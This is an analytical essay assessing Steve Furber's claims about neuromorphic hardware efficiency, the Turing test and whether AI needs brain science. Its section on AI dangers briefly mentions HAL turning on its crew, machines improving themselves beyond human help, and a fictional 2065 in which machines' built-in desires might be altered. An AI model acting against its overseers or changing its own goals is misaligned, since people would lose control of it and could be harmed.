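Julian Büchel of IBM Research objected on the panel that AI has already taken up the idea. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each input to only a few of them. Büchel thought that state-of-the-art models use about 10% of their weights for each input. He added that researchers get the best results for a given amount of computation by using many very small experts and activating only a few.

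In the example above, using 10% of the weights, Büchel's figure, reduces the 100 million operations to 10 million, which removes nine-tenths of the waste that Furber described. Those 10 million operations are still about 110 times the brain-like network's 90,000. If a model used only 1% of its weights, that factor would fall to 11. With 10% of the weights in use, the factor would be 40 if the brain-like network's percentages were 5%, and 250 if they were 2%.

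Furber's description of AI as computing everything all the time was therefore out of date for such models when he gave it. He does not return to the point in the edited recording. A hundredfold gap would still matter, though, and Scholze and colleagues give a reason to think it will be hard to close on conventional hardware. Researchers have proposed language models with a million tiny experts, but graphics processors are poorly suited to such fine-grained, irregular work.

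Mixtures of experts also save only so much, because the weights that an input does not use still take up memory. Büchel also pointed out that with very long texts the bottleneck moves to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each new word to earlier ones. The model has to keep moving a growing store of data about those earlier words, however few of its weights it uses.

### Measurements on AI tasks

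SpiNNaker2 has no special advantage on the dense multiplications that dominate conventional networks. In its most efficient mode it performed 2.77 trillion operations per second for each watt. Scholze and colleagues list 2.68 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, 2.70 for IBM's NorthPole and 5.13 for an Arm design. SpiNNaker2 achieved its figure with all the data in the chip's own memory, which holds about 20 megabytes, far too little for a large language model. Any big energy saving will have to come from sparsity or from moving less data.

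The most favourable language-model result comes from Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip. Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its weights take only three values, so additions can replace most multiplications. The researchers estimate that Loihi 2 would use 405 millijoules for each token, or word fragment, generated. Two conventional models of similar size needed at least 719 and 785 millijoules on a Jetson, a small GPU for use outside data centres. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, a conventional model with the same number of parameters needed at least 5,500 millijoules.

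The comparison with the H100 favours Loihi 2, because the GPU was serving a single request. Data centres usually process many requests together, which spreads the energy used to fetch the weights across them. When the H100 could work on many tokens at once, as it does when reading a prompt, it used less energy per token than Loihi 2. For a 16,000-token prompt, it ran the adapted model on 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 on Loihi 2.

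Loihi 2's figures are also estimates from a preliminary implementation, and it used 8-bit weights while the two models on the Jetson used 16-bit numbers. The better of those two, Qwen2, averaged 51% on six language tests, compared with about 40% for the model on Loihi 2. The experiment also doesn't really test Furber's claim about sparse connections, since about 65% of the weights in the Loihi 2 model are not zero. Abreu and colleagues emphasize instead that Loihi 2 keeps weights beside the circuits that use them.

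A sparse model can use more energy than a conventional one on hardware that doesn't suit it. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a language model that communicates through sparse spikes. On an ordinary graphics card it used an estimated 2,848 millijoules per token, while a GPT-2 model of about the same size used 905. The spiking model drew less power but took four times as long, because the card could not process its step-by-step neuron updates efficiently.

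The energy savings may also shrink as models grow. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates how much energy a spiking version of GPT-2's attention mechanism would save. The estimated saving fell from 85% to 65% as the model grew, because larger versions needed more time steps for each input. This reduced an almost sevenfold advantage to less than threefold, and today's leading models are far larger than GPT-2.

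Two experiments on SpiNNaker2 used smaller networks. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), the chip took 61 milliseconds to process a batch of training data, and a GPU took 6.6. But SpiNNaker2 drew 0.45 watts and the GPU drew 13.5, so the chip used about a third of the energy. The paper says that firm conclusions would need better-controlled measurements. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that SpiNNaker2 used less time and energy than ordinary processors and a GPU while the network was running. But communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as the other systems used.

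| Task | Neuromorphic chip or spiking model | Conventional system | Energy compared with conventional | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, Loihi 2 and Jetson | 405 mJ per token | 719 mJ per token | 1.8 times less | Abreu and colleagues |
| Generating text, Loihi 2 and H100 with one request | 405 mJ per token | 5,500 mJ per token | 14 times less | Abreu and colleagues |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt, Loihi 2 and H100 | 3.7 mJ per token | 0.9 mJ per token | 4 times more | Abreu and colleagues |
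| Generating text, spiking model and GPT-2 on the same GPU | 2,848 mJ per token | 905 mJ per token | 3 times more | *SymbolicLight V1* |
| Training a small network, SpiNNaker2 and GPU | 27 mJ per batch | 89 mJ per batch | 3 times less | *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* |

None of these results comes near a factor of a thousand, but they don't rule it out, because none involves a large, capable language model with brain-like sparsity in both its connections and its activity, running on hardware made for it. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would work well, which fits Furber's remark that algorithms are now the bottleneck. His figure remains a hypothesis about what better algorithms could achieve.

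### How fast AI's demand for computing is growing

The announcement of the November 2026 Royal Society meeting that Furber co-organised more confidently promises "transformative gains in energy efficiency without compromising performance". The measurements so far do not support this. The organisers planned two days on research into materials, devices and systems, and a third on practical uses.

The announcement also describes AI's demand for computing power as doubling every two to three months, without giving a source or a period. At that rate, demand would grow between 16-fold and 64-fold in a year. Supply has grown much more slowly, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024,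 or grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's November estimate of capacity for running AI agents shows faster growth, 4.6-fold in a year, which is still a doubling only about every five and a half months.

Customers may want far more computing than they can buy, so chip sales cannot disprove the society's figure for demand. But if demand grew 16-fold a year and new supply 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would widen about sixfold in one year and fortyfold in two, which is hard to believe as a lasting trend. Electricity use may also grow more slowly than computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. The slower estimates better support the case for more efficient hardware, which doesn't depend on the two-to-three-month figure.

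### A neuromorphic zoo

At the Manchester panel, an audience member asked what publicly funded research should focus on. Furber proposed a "neuromorphic zoo", a physical or virtual place where people could try out many different neuromorphic systems and develop applications. This would be one way to look for the killer application that he said was missing in 2022. Part of it already exists, since the Human Brain Project gave researchers remote access to SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, a machine in Heidelberg. Etienne-Cummings said that the annual Telluride workshop in the United States had played this role for 30 years.

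Damien Querlioz, a researcher at Paris-Saclay, wanted public money to do more than make the AI industry's existing methods cheaper. He suggested exploring other kinds of AI, perhaps more personal and less dependent on giant data centres. His suggestion is compatible with building a collection of existing machines, but such a collection is better suited to finding uses for current designs than to inventing new ones.

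Furber also reminded the audience that neuromorphic products are not new. Early laptop touchpads used neuromorphic circuits to interpret finger movements. In the 1990s, André van Schaik, who has since taken over the chair at Manchester, developed a chip that tracked the ball in Logitech trackballs for about 20 years. These examples show that the approach can succeed in small devices that respond to movement. They are closer to his "Hey Siri" example than to a large language model in a data centre.

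### From SpiNNcloud to Sparxity

The main commercial test of Furber's ideas is a company, originally called SpiNNcloud, that people from TU Dresden founded in 2021 to sell SpiNNaker2 systems. SpiNNcloud put the technology on general sale in its May 2024 release, *Sandia National Laboratories is Among the First Customers Using SpiNNaker2*, and credited Furber as its pioneer. In August 2025, Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced its own machine to explore how such computers could help with nuclear deterrence (Sandia, 2025). EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that the company secured €10 million that year and that the large machine at TU Dresden has 35,000 chips.

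On 28 October 2026 the company announced its new name, Sparxity, and a multi-million-dollar sale to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. It says the name supports its "vision to only compute what matters" (Sparxity, 2026). *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the Jülich system has 656,640 cores. That corresponds to 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips.

*Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports encouraging figures from the company, which said it had made more than 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks, won more than 30 customers and quadrupled its revenue between 2024 and 2025. The company did not disclose how much of its $90 million in total funding came from the latest round. One of the investors, GlobalFoundries, also manufactures SpiNNaker2. A letter of intent with T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, could bring the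 technology into commercial data centres, but the customers named so far are mostly research institutions.

Sales show that people want to try the machines, but they don't measure how much energy the machines save. Before the renaming, chief executive Hector Gonzalez said in Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC system* that the company's systems were 18 times more energy efficient than current GPUs. By November 2026 the company claimed an 18-fold saving only for certain machine-learning work, which is more consistent with SpiNNaker2's ordinary performance on dense multiplications.

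Sparxity is developing a chip for AI models that use a very small and constantly changing part of their network. Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) reports that the company aims to produce answers up to 44 times faster in extremely sparse models. This target is for speed, not energy use. One of Sparxity's advisers, Xu Owen He, worked at Google DeepMind on a model with millions of tiny experts, and says that current hardware limits how far such designs can go. Sparxity is betting that mainstream AI will keep becoming sparser and that it will need different chips to do so, which combines Furber's argument with Büchel's reply.

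## The claim that AI needs an understanding of the brain to become intelligent

Furber has argued since at least 2012 that machines are not yet intelligent and that the way to make them intelligent is to study the brain. He starts with Alan Turing, who in 1950 expected machines to hold a convincingly human conversation by the end of the century, but they did not. Furber thinks this is because nobody has worked out what natural intelligence is, so engineers don't know what they are trying to imitate.

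### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an experiment he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. In *Artificial Intelligence vs The Human Brain*, an undated article probably from 2016, Furber says the machine passes if most judges cannot get the answer right most of the time. Turing's own forecast was less demanding, that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

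Furber says Turing believed that the computers of his day were fast enough to pass the Turing test and needed only more memory, about a gigabyte. By 2000, ordinary computers had that much memory and were a million times faster, but they still failed the test.

This leaves out part of Turing's paper. His figure was a billion binary digits, an eighth of a gigabyte. More importantly, he called the problem mainly one of programming, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. He hoped a child's brain had so little mechanism that engineers could easily imitate it. Today's language models get their abilities from training, so teaching the machine, as he suggested, has mattered more than extra memory alone.

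Furber often illustrates the gap between people and machines with things that small children do. In Oxford University Press' *Conversations in computing* (2016), he said that babies learn to recognise their mothers, while programming a computer to recognise a face was "possible but extremely hard". He thought engineers would be much better placed to build machines that could do this if scientists understood how humans do it. But Google researchers had already reported 99.63% accuracy on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015). They trained a network on at least 100 million pictures of faces, without needing to know how babies recognise them.

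### From pattern matching to "artificial stupidity"

The harshest version of the argument, that talk of a "singularity" is specious, comes from BCS's summary of Furber's 2015 Lovelace Lecture and is not a quotation from him. The first-person text in the bluedot listing is milder: "we still really haven't worked out what natural intelligence is".

Furber later reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Around 2019 he told Macdonald, in *Super ‘Human Like’ Computer*, that he would rather call today's AI "machine learning". In his University of Manchester staff profile, *Stephen Furber*, he names "Understanding the brain" as the biggest challenge in data science and AI. The profile is undated, but it lists a prize he won in 2022 and the chair he left in 2023.

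In 2022 Furber told Arm that what people call AI is "very sophisticated pattern matching". No machine had convincingly passed Turing's test in 70 years, and he thought people still didn't understand something fundamental about what the brain does "that makes us us". He said this comes down to self-awareness or consciousness. He wondered whether consciousness simply emerges from a complex system of spiking neurons, or whether explaining it will take some higher level of science.

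At the Manchester panel in February 2026, Furber said that for "artificial stupidity to become artificial intelligence", people would have to understand biology better, and that neuromorphic systems were a route to that. The Brains and Machines episode page credits a version of the phrase to Ralph Etienne-Cummings, but the transcript shows that Etienne-Cummings was repeating Furber's words with approval. In the edited recording, Furber did not mention the Turing test, although machines' failure to pass it had been his main evidence for years.

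These statements mix up three questions that each need their own evidence: what machines can do, whether they think as people do, and whether they are conscious. A machine could prove theorems without working anything like a brain, and even one that did work like a brain could do so without feeling anything.

### A machine passes the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in roughly the form Turing proposed for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people took part, some of them students and the rest recruited online. Each judge typed with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the human.

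Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Both had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without this character, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, scored 23%.

When GPT-4.5 played a character, it passed by Furber's standard, because judges were right only 27% of the time. When it did not, judges were right 64% of the time, so it failed his standard but still fulfilled Turing's forecast, about 25 years later than Turing predicted.

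There are reasonable objections to the result. Five minutes is short, the judges were not experts, and many of them just made small talk. ELIZA's score shows that some judges were easy to fool. GPT-4.5's score is also oddly high, because a perfect imitation would be chosen only half the time. Judges who prefer the machine to a real person must have a mistaken idea of what people sound like. A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets a much harder test, in which each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours.

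Furber could therefore still say that no machine has passed "convincingly", though he has never specified how long or how expert the questioning should be. A bigger problem for his argument is that if machines' failure was evidence that engineers needed a theory of natural intelligence, their success without one is evidence that they didn't need it. Saying now that the test never measured intelligence would protect his conclusion from this evidence, but would also remove the original reason for believing it.

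In *Realising Turing's Dream*, Furber (2017) wrote as a 112-year-old looking back from 2065. In the story, scientists first work out how brains learn from a few examples, what the feedback connections between groups of neurons do, and why brains need sleep. By the end of the 2020s, this knowledge has made deep networks obsolete and produced teddy bears that walk, talk and become slow and dull when they're tired. The mathematics of self-awareness and emotion follows in the 2040s, and only then does a machine pass the Turing test. The story is playful fiction, not a forecast, but it shows how he thought the steps depended on one another. In reality, deep networks passed the test before scientists had this understanding of the brain.

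### What machines can do without a theory of the brain

In the same essay Furber wrote that machines of 2016 did not "understand" anything and had made no real progress towards human-like general intelligence since 1950. Machines can do much more now. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which Furber competed for Britain in 1970 (*Steve’s Story*). The contest's graders gave Gemini 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

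The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the same time limit as the students. Its developers did not need to know how the brain processes information. If this is pattern matching, then pattern matching is enough to write correct proofs for hard new problems, and calling a machine a pattern matcher no longer helps us much to predict what it will be unable to do.

Furber's staff profile mentions "current AI roadblocks" that brain research might overcome, but he doesn't name them there. Even where AI is clearly weak, the solution could come from neuroscience or from more of the engineering that produced the progress so far.

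### Whether machines think as people do

Furber's claim that AI works differently from a brain is better supported. His 2017 essay lists the differences. A deep network lacks the brain's spikes and sparse connections, and it sends signals mainly forwards through its layers, whereas groups of neurons in the brain nearly always connect in both directions. The network learns by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the layers and adjusts the connections responsible. Brains learn in several ways, including growing new synapses and even neurons.

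A few of these contrasts have weakened. Mixtures of experts use only part of the network at a time, and a language model feeds each word it produces back in as input for the next. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, did not come from studying the cortex. *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024) is an interview with Zador, a neuroscientist who strongly favours exchange between the two fields. Even he called transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of that exchange, because they bear so little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain.

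A machine doesn't necessarily have to work like a brain to be intelligent. Furber's doctoral research explored whether ideas from wasps could improve jet engines, but engineers had built jet aircraft decades earlier without needing to understand wasps. Biology may likewise be a source of improvements to AI systems that already work.

The February panel disagreed about how much biology is worth copying. Julian Büchel of IBM was sceptical of electronic devices with richer, more lifelike behaviour. In his experience they usually make a network perform worse, and he had not seen a large demonstration that used the extra complexity. Etienne-Cummings, commenting afterwards, said he thinks this richness is what AI is missing, including varied neurons and synapses, the brain's chemistry, and glia (cells that support neurons). He conceded that there may be no theory yet of what the added complexity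 does. Without one, engineers can't easily tell which details matter, which is a fair argument for Furber's kind of research. However, the systems that work so far support Büchel's view.

### Consciousness

Neither passing the Turing test nor proving a mathematical theorem can show whether a machine has experiences. If intelligence includes consciousness, as Furber's 2022 answer suggests, then no demonstration of ability would be enough to show that a machine is intelligent, and the Turing test was never a suitable test of intelligence.

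Turing had already answered this objection. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at Manchester, argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that we cannot directly check what other people feel either, so we judge them by what they say and do. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but thought we could test machines without solving the mystery first. Furber uses Turing's test to measure machine intelligence but agrees with Jefferson about what machines lack.

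Brain science does have a strong claim to relevance on consciousness, because the main scientific theories of it come from studying humans and animals. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues used several of these theories to list features that a conscious machine might have. They judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed features. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Furber's question about a "higher level of science" is partly about that assumption, and nobody has settled it. An answer might tell us how to treat machines, but it is not clear that it would make them more capable.

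### What the brain might still teach AI

The best reply on Furber's behalf is that machines have matched some human abilities only by using far more data. He told Macdonald that a famous Google network needed 10 million pictures of cats, whereas his two-year-old grandson could recognise cats after seeing one. The figure seems to come from a 2012 experiment in which Google researchers trained a network on 10 million stills from YouTube videos, not all of which showed cats. Furber also admitted that the comparison was unfair, since the network started from nothing and the boy had spent two years building a model of the world.

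A modern language model is more like the grandson in this respect, because once trained it can often pick up a new task from a few examples. But its training takes far more language than a child's. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models in the Turing test, on more than 15 trillion word fragments. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model needed roughly 100,000 times as much language. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people, which makes any exact ratio misleading, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

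Furber also told Macdonald that animals never stop learning, while a network usually stops once its expensive training is over. A language model can use new information within a conversation, but its connections don't change until its developers train it again. Brains show that a system can learn continuously from modest amounts of data, on about 20 watts. They are the only working example of this, though engineers might find another way to do it.

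Researchers still disagree about how much they will learn from the brain. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found the connection between the fields is real and growing. Citations show that researchers use one another's work, but they don't show that AI would stall without neuroscience. A caption in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, who has worked on both subjects at Google and Meta, suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still offer insights for AI in the long term. Panellists at Stanford University disagreed about whether neuroscience would inspire future AI, but agreed that AI tools would greatly advance neuroscience.

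That is close to the reverse of Furber's original plan, in which brain science would come first and better AI would follow. It also fits his experience with SpiNNaker, whose contributions to brain science he calls modest. The evidence supports a weaker claim than his, that the brain is a promising source of more efficient ways of learning. It does not show that AI must wait for neuroscience to explain intelligence.

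### The singularity and "the ultimate threat"

Furber has said more about the dangers of AI than his technical lectures suggest, though mostly in passing and before today's language models. In the article from about 2016, he discussed Bill Gates's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves faster and faster without human help. "I consider myself to be a singularity sceptic," he wrote. He suspected that intelligence has many dimensions and so is not a single quantity that can be amplified. One dimension he gave was the skill of kicking a ball past people trying to stop you, which he noted society seems to value most.

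This is a reason to doubt that machines will improve at everything together. But a machine that improves itself needs only the skills used in AI research, such as programming and mathematics, and can still be very bad at football. Without an understanding of intelligence, nobody can be confident that it has an upper limit.

His other argument was that a computer that mimicked human intelligence would at first fill an aircraft hangar and use a million times more power than a brain. He told Macdonald that such a computer would be no "real threat" as a competitor to biological brains. A brain uses 20 to 25 watts, so the computer would use 20 to 25 megawatts, which agrees with the "tens of megawatts" he gives in the University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain*. In that feature, he also rules out a "walking, talking" android "any time in the near future". The feature is undated,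 but it mentions the television series *Westworld*, which began in October 2016.

These figures are for a full model of a human brain, so they don't limit AI built in other ways, as today's AI is. A program also doesn't have to fit inside a robot to do harm, since it can run on computers in a building of any size and act over a network.

When asked about ethics in 2016, Furber told Oxford University Press that if machines became sentient, people would have to ask whether they could switch them off, but he thought that was a very long way away. He expected the question of who is responsible when a driverless car crashes to come up long before machine rights. He also expected cybersecurity to become a growing problem for the computer industry. He later told Macdonald that implants that might extend a person's memory were not far off and would give ethicists a lot to think about.

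The 2017 essay comes closest to discussing AI safety and jobs. It tells a story in which, by 2065, machines look after children and the elderly, police the streets, fix the plumbing and do most farm work. They fill gaps in the workforce, including low-paid jobs that people no longer want, and are no threat because humans set their desires at the factory. The narrator then wonders what would happen if the machines, or someone hostile, began to change those desires, and hopes that a "quantum-secure desire encryption module" will prevent it. Besides such tampering, AI alignment researchers worry about whether developers can give a machine the desires they intend in the first place, which Furber takes for granted in the essay.

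Furber's best-known remark on the subject, and his most casual, came in the 2023 interview *Steve's Story*, where he chose *2001: A Space Odyssey* as his favourite film. When the interviewer mentioned its AI themes, Furber replied that HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew, had not been superseded "as an illustration of the ultimate threat", then went straight back to discussing the film. The remark shows that he thinks HAL illustrates the danger well, but not how likely he thinks the danger is. He has said very little publicly about regulating AI or the safety of current language models, and this is not evidence of a view either way.

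### The AI bubble

Furber made his "artificial stupidity" remark at the end of an answer to an audience member at the February panel, who had asked whether AI was a bubble like the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Furber replied that the stock-market bubble would "almost certainly" burst, because the valuations of AI companies were "clearly stupidly unsustainable". He said AI itself would survive, since a crash would only lose money for stockbrokers and, "slightly more importantly, my pension fund". He thought neuromorphic computing faced some of the same risk, but less of it, because investors had not valued it nearly as highly.

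Others were more optimistic. Büchel accepted that some investors had backed the wrong companies and that even OpenAI might run out of money, but he expected the main companies to survive and AI to spread into every part of business and government. He cited programmers who had already stopped writing code themselves. Another panellist said that AI had repeatedly done things that had seemed impossible a year earlier. Tamalika Banerjee, who runs a start-up developing memory chips, said only that time would tell.

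Furber and Büchel could both be right, because a technology can be useful while shares in the companies that sell it are overpriced. The internet was still useful when dot-com shares collapsed in 2000. Furber's prediction is hard to test because he did not say when the crash would come or how far prices would fall.
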